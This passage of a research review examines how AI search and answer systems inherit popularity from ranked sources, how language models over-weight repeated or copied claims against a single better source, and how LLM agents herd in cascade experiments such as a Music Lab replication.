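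Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, found much the same with 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google. GPT-4o mini with search took almost nothing from social media and forums. It cited Wikipedia for 49% of the questions, and 27.3% of its citations were to encyclopedias and other reference works. Such a system may avoid the most upvoted comment and still rely on a few well-known sites. Relying on them is often sensible, because they have editors and forums mostly don't, but a site's reputation also comes partly from earlier attention.

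Google's AI Overviews are a harder case because they use Google's ranking systems. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitted 55,393 trending searches over 40 days and got 7,583 overviews. On average, 29.8% of the sites an overview cited were not on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Only 31.5% were among the top five results.

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared individual pages instead of sites and found even less overlap. They ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now several generations old. On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the overview or the ordinary results for a query appeared in both. Each list had about nine pages, so the two shared roughly three.

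The overviews also drew less on popular sites and on social media than ordinary Google results did.

| Measure | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews | Another AI system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queries whose first source is one of the 1,000 most popular sites (Grossman and colleagues) | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| All sources that come from those 1,000 sites (Grossman and colleagues) | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
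| Links to platforms with little editorial control (Xu and colleagues) | 49.9% | 14.2% | – |
| Citations of social media and forums (Huang and colleagues) | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% (GPT-4o mini with search) |

The last two rows differ so much partly because the studies used different queries and definitions. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, half of them about sport, and counted YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which appear often in results for such searches. Both studies still found less of this material in the overviews than in the ordinary results.

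AI Overviews may still depend on popularity when they cite pages that are missing from the first page of results for the user's question. As described earlier, Google's AI features can turn one question into several related searches, and a missing page may rank at the top for one of those. The overview would then still follow Google's ranking, but for searches the user never sees. Neither study could observe these searches, so this explanation is untested. It resembles the argument of Fortunato and colleagues, except that the variety of queries comes from the system instead of from different users.

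Some of the shift away from popular sites happens because publishers block AI crawlers, not because of how a system judges evidence. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited. All of them block the crawler Google uses to gather material for Gemini. Popular sites were still less likely to appear after the researchers accounted for blocking, but blocking can remove good popular sources along with bad ones.

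Xu and colleagues' comparison of source quality also gave mixed results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the whole first page of results. The overviews scored higher largely because they left out the lower part of the page, where there was more social media. The first three results alone averaged 0.75, slightly higher than the overviews of the same searches, so a person who read only those three would have seen sources about as credible.

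Moving away from the majority can also produce errors. Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua several hours before it took place. The AI overview listed Paul as the winner and cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained that claim. Requiring a second source to confirm the result would have prevented this mistake.

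### Does searching narrow what models say?

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that AI answers varied more when models used search than when they relied on memory. One might expect the reverse if popular pages dominate search results. The researchers put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics to 27 language models, with and without retrieved text. They then broke the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

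To measure the range of claims, they used a formula from ecology called Hill–Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. The result can be read as a number of equally common claims. If half of a set of battery answers said "yes" and half said "no", D would be 2. If nine in ten said "yes", it would be about 1.4, because the minority claim would add little.

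Retrieval widened the range of claims in the models' answers, raising their average on this measure from about 940 when they worked from memory to about 1,600. The text of the top Google results, without a model to summarise it, scored 3,110, 18.7% more than the best model, GPT-5.

This is good evidence that a model's memory can be narrower than the web, even when the web pages come from a ranked search. But it doesn't test popularity ranking, because the retrieved passages all came from the top 20 Google results and the researchers shuffled the order of many of them to vary what the models read. A live system that always passes on the same top few passages could produce a much narrower range. The measure also pools the answers to 200 requests, whereas a user normally reads one, and it counts false claims as much as true ones.

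Retrieval also added more variety on topics whose search results were more varied. The correlation was 0.73 when Wright and colleagues averaged the results by country. If the top results for the battery question are five copies of one post, retrieval can add little variety.

### Which systems inherit popularity

Systems that search a single site with votes probably inherit the most herding. Reddit Answers has the strongest measured link between popularity and selection, and it draws on comments whose scores depend partly on timing and luck. Search tools for other forums, review sites and question-and-answer sites may well behave similarly if they rank by votes, but the figure of 2.88 may not apply to them.

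Popularity affects AI Overviews less directly. They use Google's ranking systems but often cite different pages from those the user would see, and they leave out much of the social media. Forum votes hardly matter for the OpenAI models with web search, but the standing of encyclopedias and official bodies seems to matter a lot. When these models answer without searching, a claim's popularity can still affect the answer through the training data. Wright and colleagues' results suggest that such answers may give a narrower view than those based on search.

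All these audits of web search measured the popularity of pages or sites, not of claims. The two can differ, as when a little-known site repeats the most common claim on the web, or when the only careful test of a claim appears on a famous site. If three health agencies and an encyclopedia all rely on the same old trial, a system that cites them instead of a forum still has only one independent source of evidence.

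## How a model weighs repeated claims against a single better source

Suppose the search for the battery question puts the test report and all five forum posts in the model's prompt. Whether the model answers correctly then depends on how much weight it gives each document, and in particular on whether it counts the posts as five sources or one.

### What five copies are worth

The correct weighing is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely before the model reads anything. The early post rests on a couple of weeks of casual use, so assume it has a 0.6 probability of being right, and the test report 0.8. A "yes" from such a post is 1.5 times as likely if the battery tolerates fast charging as if it doesn't (0.6 against 0.4). A "no" from the report is four times as likely if the battery doesn't tolerate it as if it does (0.8 against 0.2).

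The odds from independent sources multiply. If all five posters had used the battery themselves, without reading one another's posts, their combined odds for "yes" would be 1.5 to the fifth power, or 7.6 to 1. Dividing by the report's 4 leaves odds of 1.9 to 1, or a probability of 65.5%, so "yes" would still be the more likely answer even though the report is better than any one post. It would take at least four independent posts to outweigh the report.

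A copy multiplies the odds by one, because someone who repeats the early post without testing the battery will write "yes" whether or not the battery tolerates fast charging. The five posts together therefore favour "yes" by only 1.5 to 1. The report outweighs them, so the probability of "yes" is 27%.

The same six documents can therefore support either answer, depending on who copied whom. Even when the posts are copies, a 27% probability is too high to justify a flat "no", so the answer should be "probably not".

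### Sources that are partly independent

Many agreeing sources are neither fully independent nor exact copies. One of the later posters might have fast-charged her own battery for a weekend before repeating the claim. For k sources whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another, the effective number of independent sources is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If k estimates have errors of equal variance, and each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times the variance of a single estimate. The effective number of estimates is how many independent ones would give an equally precise average. It equals k/(1 + (k − 1)r), which is k when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1.

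Using the effective number as the power to which one raises the early post's odds gives a rough answer for the battery.

| Correlation between the five posts' errors | Effective number of posts | Probability of "yes" after reading the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 65.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 51.5% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 38.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 32.9% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 27.3% |

Even a little dependence between posts removes most of the majority's advantage. Adding posts doesn't restore it, because the effective number of independent posts cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, even a million posts count as no more than 3.3 independent ones, which is too few to outweigh the report because that takes 3.4.

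*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits the formula to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. The formula is exact when errors follow a bell curve, but only approximate for yes-or-no claims. Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing yes-or-no reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 1.70 independent reports if each is right 65% of the time. The formula gives 1.88, so the middle rows of the table probably overstate the posts' weight slightly.

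Dependence between sources is common. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles. The true share must be higher, since the sample left out many articles that could have matched. Most of the copies came from news agencies or from papers with the same owner.

Sources can also make the same mistake without copying each other. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Five AI-written pages about the battery could therefore provide less evidence than five independent sources, even if none of them drew on another.

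### Naive herding

In standard cascade theory, people know how much evidence is behind each earlier choice. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve herding in rich-information settings*, studied people who don't. These naive herders believe each earlier person's action reflects only that person's private information. So they count the first person's evidence once in the first action and again in the action of everyone the first person influenced.

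A version of the battery forum shows how much harm this does. Home tests are still right 70% of the time, but posters give their exact odds instead of just "yes" or "no", which should let a rational crowd learn the truth. Suppose the first two tests come out "yes" and all the later ones "no".

The first poster writes odds of 7 to 3 in favour of "yes". The second combines this with his own "yes" result and writes 5.4 to 1. The third gets a "no", which she should combine with only the second post, since that already includes the first. If she is naive, she multiplies the odds in both posts, divides by 7/3 for her own "no", and also writes 5.4 to 1. The fourth and fifth also get "no" and do the same with all the earlier posts, writing about 30 to 1 and about 880 to 1. Three of the five tests came out "no", so someone who counted each test once would favour "no" by 7 to 3.

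Eyster and Rabin found that naive herders can settle on the wrong action even when information is so rich that rational people never would. They also become fully confident, whether or not they are right. Their odds keep growing as more people join, unlike those in a rational cascade, so a contrary report of any given strength will eventually come too late to change their minds.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) summarise a related result by Eyster and Rabin, that rational people should imitate others only to a limited extent in virtually all settings, because earlier imitation makes a group's behaviour "massively redundant". They think it unrealistic to expect people to discount this redundancy fully. The same mistake can occur twice when a language model reads a forum. The posters may have treated one another's views as independent, which would make their stated confidence too high, and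 the model may then treat their posts as separate evidence.

### Repetition against reputation

When five posts say the same thing, a model might respond to the number of people who agree or merely to the number of times the claim appears. Early experiments didn't separate these two effects. In 2024, Xie et al. and Jin et al. both found that models tend to follow the majority of the texts they are given. The same year, Wan, Wallace and Klein studied which texts sway models' answers, but they looked at relevance and style, not at who the source was.

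In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) separately varied the source of a claim and how often it was repeated. They tested 13 open-weight models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of invented entities such as people, places and products. In a typical prompt, two tables gave different nationalities for the same person, and the model had to choose between them. Neither nationality was more plausible, and the model could not have learned the answer in training. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. They presented the tables in both orders so that any tendency to pick the first one would cancel out.

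All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Eleven ranked both governments and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A popularity signal that is still visible in the prompt can therefore affect the answer directly, in addition to any effect on retrieval like the one found in Reddit Answers.

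Repeating a claim reversed the ranking of sources. The study attributed one claim to a government source and a conflicting claim to social media users, and presented the users' claim in three ways.

| How the prompt presented the social media claim | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |
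| One user, with the table printed twice | 30.0 |

The first arrangement could justify some change in preference, because two users might have found the same information separately. But the change was nearly as large in the third arrangement, which has only one user. The models mostly kept their preference for the government source when two users were named above one table. The number of copies of the text mattered far more than the number of people behind it. The tendency to favour a claim because its text appears more than once in the input is called repetition bias.

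When Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice, repetition bias weakened, but in most cases the original ranking of sources did not fully return.

Training worked better. The researchers started with two copies of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study. One copy, the teacher, stayed unchanged and received prompts in which each table appeared once. They trained the other, the student, to give the same answer probabilities as the teacher even when the student's prompt repeated one of the tables. A second part of the training objective kept the student close to the teacher on prompts without repetition, so that it would keep its preferences between sources. Training used newspapers and individuals as sources, while the final test used governments and social media users, and a prompt with an instruction to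 consider credibility.

When a government source contradicted repeated information with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When government sources and social media users contradicted each other, the effect fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

This shows that repetition bias is avoidable, but the training that remedies it doesn't teach a model to recognise independent evidence. After training, the model also responded more similarly whether two users had separate tables or were both named above one table. If the users with separate tables had each established the fact independently, the second table would have been real evidence, and the trained model might give it too little weight.

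### One document reworded, or several documents

Forum posters rarely repeat each other word for word. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested rewordings with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade searched Google for pages on both sides of each question and kept one paragraph from each page, for a total of 15,058, or about nine per question.

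When four models read all the paragraphs for a question, they agreed with the majority 68–73% of the time. This figure may overstate the majority's influence, because some of the models would have given the majority's answer without reading anything, and the majority may often have been right. The study doesn't report how much agreement rose after reading.

The experiment with rewordings is more informative. On 200 questions, Naphade gave the models up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. In one condition the documents came from different pages, and in the other they were an OpenAI model's rewordings of a single document. All four models changed their answers more often with the rewordings.

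| Model | Answers changed by different documents | Answers changed by rewordings of one | Documents per change: different | Documents per change: rewordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 (a small version) | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Naphade averaged the last two columns only over questions where the answer changed, so they don't necessarily contradict the first two, even though the models needed more rewordings than different documents to change an answer. For Llama, different documents were more persuasive when the prompt contained one or two of them, but rewordings became more persuasive as the prompt grew. The rewordings seem to have worked by accumulating, as one would expect from repetition bias.

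This result does not isolate the effect of double counting. Judges had rated three-quarters of the paragraphs in GroupQA as weak evidence, so the different documents may have included several that hardly addressed the question, while every rewording of a relevant document remained relevant. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured text written by language models, and in Naphade's experiment only the rewordings were written that way. Either difference could make rewordings more persuasive even if the number of sources was not miscounted.

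Opposing evidence in the prompt made repetition less effective. When Naphade began with one document on each side, the models changed their answers much less often. For Llama, further rewordings then lost their effect faster than different documents did, though in smaller models rewordings sometimes still had the stronger effect. The battery prompt is closer to this condition because it contains the test report. The report's presence could therefore reduce the effect of the copies, apart from the evidence it provides.

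The order of the documents had a smaller effect. With balanced evidence, Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the document that supported it came first. Users also can't reliably find out which document influenced a model's answer by asking it. Naphade removed documents one at a time to find the one whose removal changed Llama's answer the most, and Llama identified that document for only 26% of questions.

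### Do larger models keep their own answers?

Naphade concluded that larger models hardly respond to documents, which means they can't herd on them but can't learn from a good test report either. On the study's measure, reading moved Llama 3.1 70B's probability of "yes" by only 0.0074, about a tenth as much as DeepSeek-R1-8B's. Across ten models from the Llama and Qwen families, this movement declined as parameter count rose.

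The first figure probably makes Llama look more resistant to change than it was. It nearly matches the change in Llama's average probability of "yes", which rose from 0.681 to 0.688. In that average, moves towards "yes" on some questions cancel moves towards "no" on others. Llama still changed its answer on 12.1% of the questions. Gemini's average moved even less, from 0.640 to 0.641, but Gemini changed 21.5% of its answers, more than any other model. The trend across the ten models is also mild, with the fitted curve falling by only about a third between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

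Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models give up their own answers too easily. They measured the probability a model gave each answer, then showed it an outside claim and measured again. By Bayes' rule, the model should multiply its full initial odds by the odds that the new evidence supports. In arithmetic problems, all nine models tested gave their initial odds too little weight, as if raising them to a power between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model began with odds of 9 to 1 for its own answer over the one an outside source proposed, it would in effect weigh the outside claim against odds of between 1.6 and 4.2 to 1.

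This discount makes herding easier, because a model's own knowledge can be useful private evidence. Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models in eight subject areas and found that the number of parameters did not determine how a model weighed outside evidence. The two studies may both be right about their own material, since contested questions about society differ from sums with a single right answer. But they give no good reason to expect a larger model to resist a popular mistake just because of its size.

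Kawada and Kellis also found that each additional piece of evidence moves a model less than the one before. Five copies of a post may therefore move a model more than one copy does, but less than five times as much. Some models rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it, then adopted it when solving the problem. In logic puzzles this happened 93–100% of the time. A model may therefore follow a forum post even if it can explain why the post is weak evidence.

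### What forced choices leave out

Schuster and colleagues had their models choose between two answers without writing any reasoning, and Naphade's main measurements also used short yes-or-no answers. In Schuster's tests, the sensible reply would usually have been that the tables disagreed and the answer was uncertain. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, and 11 of the 13 kept the same ranking of sources, so the preference between sources doesn't come only from having two options. However, the published test of this added option did not include repeated claims.

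Metales and colleagues asked four models to judge 80 false claims about invented people and varied the number of reports in the prompt. With no reports, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% and phi4, a Microsoft model, accepted 21%. With three identical reports from different outlets, Llama 3.2 accepted 71% and phi4 accepted 90%.

A forced choice between "true" and "false" can understate repetition bias as well as exaggerate it, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only those two options, the model called 64% of the claims true after one report and 76% after three copies, a difference too small to rule out chance. When it could also answer "unsure", it called 11% true after one report and 59% after three copies. Presumably many of its "true" answers to a single report in the forced choice were guesses.

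Gemini 2.5 Pro was more likely to accept a claim when the reports were worded differently. It accepted every claim that appeared in three differently worded reports, with or without the "unsure" option. That may be reasonable, since the prompt didn't indicate whether the outlets had copied one another and different wording is some evidence of separate reporting, but the same inference would be wrong in the battery example.

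Gemini 2.5 Pro also misused explicit information about copying, but in the opposite direction. When given a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, it accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% with a single report and no note. Three reprints of a story can't be worse evidence than the story alone. The model rejected true claims in the same way, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

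Whether repetition sways a model depends even on the format of the test. Showing one user's table twice swayed all of Schuster's models, including Llama 3.2 3B. Metales and colleagues tested a compressed version of that Llama model, and it accepted none of the false claims when all three copies came from one outlet. It was persuaded only when the copies came from different outlets. Schuster's models chose between two conflicting tables, while the model in the Metales experiment judged one claim with no opposing evidence.

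These forced-choice tests of older models show that repeating text can change a model's answer when nothing else changes. They can't show how often a current system would answer a real question wrongly. A current system can reason before it replies, describe a disagreement or search again, and real sources come with dates, methods and other clues to their quality. Naphade asked models to reason step by step and found almost no change in their answers, but the request came after they had already answered, so it was a weak test of models that reason first.

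### Recent models

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models, including several from 2026, on 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagreed. One series of prompts added agreement in three steps. The prompt first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass it on, and finally had that speaker base the report on a separate observation. Only the last step adds an independent origin. The figures are changes, in percentage points, in how often the model chose the claim.

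| Model | Repeating the report | Adding a second speaker | Adding a separate observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

GPT-5.4 nearly ignored agreement that added no evidence and responded strongly to new evidence. GPT-6 Sol even moved away from a claim when the prompt repeated it. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse. The first two steps, which add no evidence, together changed its choices by 27 points, the same amount as the separate observation.

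Zhang and colleagues also tested how models use a source's record. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight, and the researchers swapped the two records to see whether the model's choice changed. With two possible answers, a source that is right half the time is no better than chance, so the swap should reverse nearly every choice. It changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33 and GPT-5.4's by 6.3. When asked, all three models could almost always identify the source with the better record. So GPT-5.4 would be good at discounting the copied battery posts, but it might not give the test report enough extra weight for its author's record.

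Shao and colleagues set a harder problem. Two sources each produced three reports about a hidden fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. In the prompt, the researchers told the model which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were related. The model had to state a probability, which the researchers compared with the exact answer from Bayes' rule.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. Smaller and older models were much worse. When three reports were copies and should have counted as one, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5 32B gave them 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B gave them 5.5. GPT-6 Luna instead often repeated the starting probability in the prompt.

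The two best models had also been allowed to reason, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning switched off, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. A further run suggests that writing out reasoning helps. When the researchers told the models not to show their reasoning, the number of Haiku's answers within 0.001 of the exact probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. This run took place later than the main one, so the instruction may not be the only cause.

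Telling a model to count each source once is a risky substitute for weighing the reports correctly. In this experiment, an instruction to use only the first report from each source nearly eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were copies. But when the reports were independent, the same instruction made Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol discard good evidence, and their answers became much less accurate.

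Even the best models were less exact in another run, where the researchers described the dependence between reports in words and withheld the numbers. Opus 5.5 matched the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. Much of this drop was unavoidable, since the exact probability depends on the withheld numbers. Opus 5.5 still came fairly close. At one level of dependence, it gave three agreeing reports the weight of 1.86 independent ones, when the correct weight was 1.70.

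These results make it hard to argue that language models in general can't tell copies from independent evidence. The best recent models can account for shared sources when the prompt identifies them. The five battery posts don't have these labels, so a model would have to notice for itself that they all describe the same couple of weeks of charging. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues tested that. The closest evidence is from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, which accepted every false claim once three outlets had each worded it differently.

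## What happens when models see what earlier models chose

In the experiments described so far, a single model read a fixed set of sources, and no other model read its answer. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes one such experiment on medical diagnosis. A model was told of one symptom that pointed to appendicitis with 66.7% probability, saw the diagnoses of one to three clinicians who were each right 66.7% of the time, and then gave its own diagnosis. The paper calls this an "information cascade paradigm", but it covers only one step of a cascade. In a real cascade, the next model would also see this model's diagnosis.

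The same amount of influence in that loop can lead to very different outcomes, depending on how models respond to each other. Suppose that models would answer "yes" to the battery question 40% of the time on their own, and that each has a 30% chance of following others instead. In one population, a model that follows others copies a randomly chosen earlier answer. In another, it gives whichever answer is ahead. After seeing a unanimous "yes", both kinds of model say "yes" 58% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), so a test that shows models a unanimous majority can't distinguish them. But if models copy at random, the effect of an early run of "yes" answers fades and the share of "yes" answers returns to 40%. If they give the leading answer, "yes" can stay ahead forever, because each new model has a 58% chance of saying "yes" while it leads.

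Tests of single models can still help predict cascades if they cover more than one level of agreement. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. One agent's measured response was enough to predict whether a post would spread through a whole network, but predictions that ignored the number of contacts failed.

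### Music Lab with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues built the full loop, in which models' choices affect what later models see. They repeated Music Lab, the song-download experiment with parallel worlds, using language models instead of people. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and gave the models only the titles and lyrics. Each agent was a model with a persona: an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

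Each of the 13 models had its own 17 worlds. In one, the independent world, 1,440 agents could not see each other's choices. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, who saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents in the same world. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and the other eight put the most recommended at the top. Each recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent acted. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

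The two stages resemble retrieval followed by answering, so popularity can affect both what an agent reads and what it recommends.

The researchers used three main measures. Two of them start from a song's share of all the recommendations in its world, written p(i) for song i. Divergence measures how far the shares in an influence world w are from those in the independent world:

D = Σᵢ p_w(i) · ln( p_w(i) / p_ind(i) ).

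It is zero if the shares are identical. (The researchers added half a recommendation to every count to avoid dividing by zero.) Unpredictability is the same measure as in the original Music Lab, the average over all songs and all 28 pairs of the eight worlds in a condition of

|p_j(i) − p_k(i)|.

Self-correction is the change in a correlation over time. The researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and calculated how closely the ranking of songs in each half matched the ranking in the independent world. The measure is

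Δρ = ρ(later half) − ρ(earlier half),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. A positive value means that choices moved back towards what independent agents preferred.

### How far the models strayed

Seeing the counts moved every model's recommendations away from its independent choices. The models' mean divergence was about nine times that of people in the original Music Lab when songs were in random order, and about four times when the most recommended songs were at the top.

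The gap narrowed because sorting had a greater effect on people. By these figures, sorting nearly quadrupled people's divergence and raised the models' by 65%. Even when the order was random, people strongly favoured songs near the top of the list, while most models chose about evenly from the whole list. These models seem to have responded mainly to a song's popularity rather than its position.

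In the sorted worlds, mean divergence across the 13 models was 1.19, which means roughly that a typical recommendation went to a song whose share was 3.3 times its share in the independent world. Sorted worlds that used the same model also differed greatly from each other. Making one match another would have required moving about 57% of its recommendations to different songs, on average, compared with 7% for two random halves of an independent world.

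Early choices had a lasting effect. Hashemi and colleagues compared how well a song's intrinsic appeal (its share in the independent world) and its share among the first 30 agents in an influence world predicted its success in that world. The table gives the correlation between intrinsic appeal and the song's share in the whole influence world, and between its share among the first 30 agents and its share among all later agents.

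| Population | Intrinsic appeal, random order | First 30, random order | Intrinsic appeal, sorted | First 30, sorted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (mean of 5) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models (mean of 8) | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The first 30 agents' choices predicted later success better than intrinsic appeal did for 12 of the 13 models in random order and for all 13 in sorted worlds. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, a small model. In its sorted worlds, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later success almost perfectly (0.998), while intrinsic appeal hardly predicted it (0.118).

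A high correlation between early and late choices doesn't prove influence by itself, since early and late agents may like the same songs. But if shared taste were the only reason for the correlation, the choices of 1,440 independent agents should predict late choices better than those of 30 early agents. Comparing the two predictors therefore gives better evidence of herding than either correlation alone.

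People's choices self-corrected in 15 of 16 influence worlds. On average, their correlation with the independent ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in random-order worlds and from 0.58 to 0.66 in sorted worlds. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change in sorted worlds was close to zero. Each world ended after 720 agents, so the experiment can't rule out that the models would have recovered later. Self-correction is also a less useful measure for a model like GPT-5, whose choices stayed fairly close to its independent ranking and left less to correct.

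More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between divergence and a general index of capability was −0.85 in sorted worlds and −0.55 in random order, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance. In sorted worlds, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, and Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. The reasoning models mostly had the higher capability scores, so the effects of reasoning and capability are hard to separate. The study also included none of today's leading models, which may well herd less on a task this simple. But even the models that diverged least did not reliably self-correct.

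Making the non-reasoning models' output less random did not reduce their herding. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four cut mean divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, and divergence fell for every model. A model that can examine more candidates before it answers may depend less on their popularity. Even so, the worlds with 12 songs still differed far more than they would have if agents had chosen independently.

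### Songs and facts

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark because the two experiments differed in several ways. People heard the songs and decided whether to download them, while models read lyrics and made recommendations. Lyrics may give a model less basis for a preference than music gives a listener, and anyone with weaker preferences has more reason to follow others. A fair comparison would need people to do the same task as the models.

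Each population also consisted of a single model. Personas add some variety, but agents that share a model probably respond similarly to a count. Mixed populations might herd less, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

The most important limit on applying this experiment to AI answers is that a song recommendation has no correct answer. An agent that recommends a popular song may have reasonably guessed that other people will like it. Divergence from independent choices therefore does not measure error, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to the battery test report.

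When models have explicit private evidence, they can show the opposite tendency. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used four models, all from 2025 or earlier, to repeat a laboratory experiment in which financial professionals had traded an asset of unknown value. Each trader received a private signal about the value and could see how others had traded. The models ignored their private signal to trade on others' actions in 0–9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When the models did so, they traded against the market trend.

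The models relied too much on their own signals, as people did in many of the urn experiments, and sometimes missed information in other traders' actions. Instructions on how to maximise profit made them follow others more often when that was the better choice, but they were still reluctant to join a herd. They were also sensitive to wording, and made very few rational decisions when the researchers used red for a high-value signal and green for a low-value one.

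The most likely explanation for the difference from the Music Lab result is that the traders' prompts contained a clear private signal, whereas a model judging songs had only vague preferences. A system answering the battery question can weigh the crowd's choice against a test report if it is given one, but if it has only a faint memory from training, it may follow the vote count. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested this explanation by varying the strength of private evidence.

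### Why careful reasoning does not prevent a cascade

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms*, proved that the cascades of economic theory also form among agents that use a language model to read text. In their example, agents judge one after another whether a social media user spreads hate speech. Each agent receives some of the user's comments, and a language model reduces them to an observation, such as whether they promote violence. A separate program uses Bayes' rule to combine this observation with the public belief, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. Later agents see the action but not the comments or the observation.

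According to the theorem, such agents will start a cascade after a finite number of steps, with probability 1. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible states, observations and actions, and that the agents know how reliable the observations are.

The proof follows the public odds between two possible states, A and B. Each visible action u changes the logarithm of these odds by

ln( P(u | A, public belief) / P(u | B, public belief) ).

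If an agent would take the same action whatever it observed, the action is equally likely in both states, and the change is zero. Otherwise, the change has a fixed minimum size, because there are only finitely many possible observations. But a Bayesian public belief has to settle, since the best forecast of tomorrow's belief is always today's. It can't settle at a moderate level while it keeps making jumps of a minimum size. The jumps also can't carry it to certainty, because a strong enough belief outweighs any single observation. So at some point actions stop carrying information, and every later agent ignores what it observes.

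The battery forum behaves this way. With tests that are right 70% of the time, posters ignore their own results once the public belief in either answer passes 70%. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that a cascade still forms, but later, if each agent also sees the observations of a fixed number of agents before it. A poster who could see the last four test results as well as her own would ignore all five only once the public belief passed 98.6%, because five agreeing tests favor an answer by odds of 69 to 1.

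This theorem uses a language model only to take measurements, and the result would be the same if people read the comments instead. It therefore doesn't explain the Music Lab result, where the models themselves determined how much weight the counts got. The theorem is more relevant to the best recent models, some of which can follow Bayes' rule almost exactly when a prompt states how reports are related. They might avoid counting copies twice, but if they saw only one another's verdicts, their answers would still stop adding evidence.

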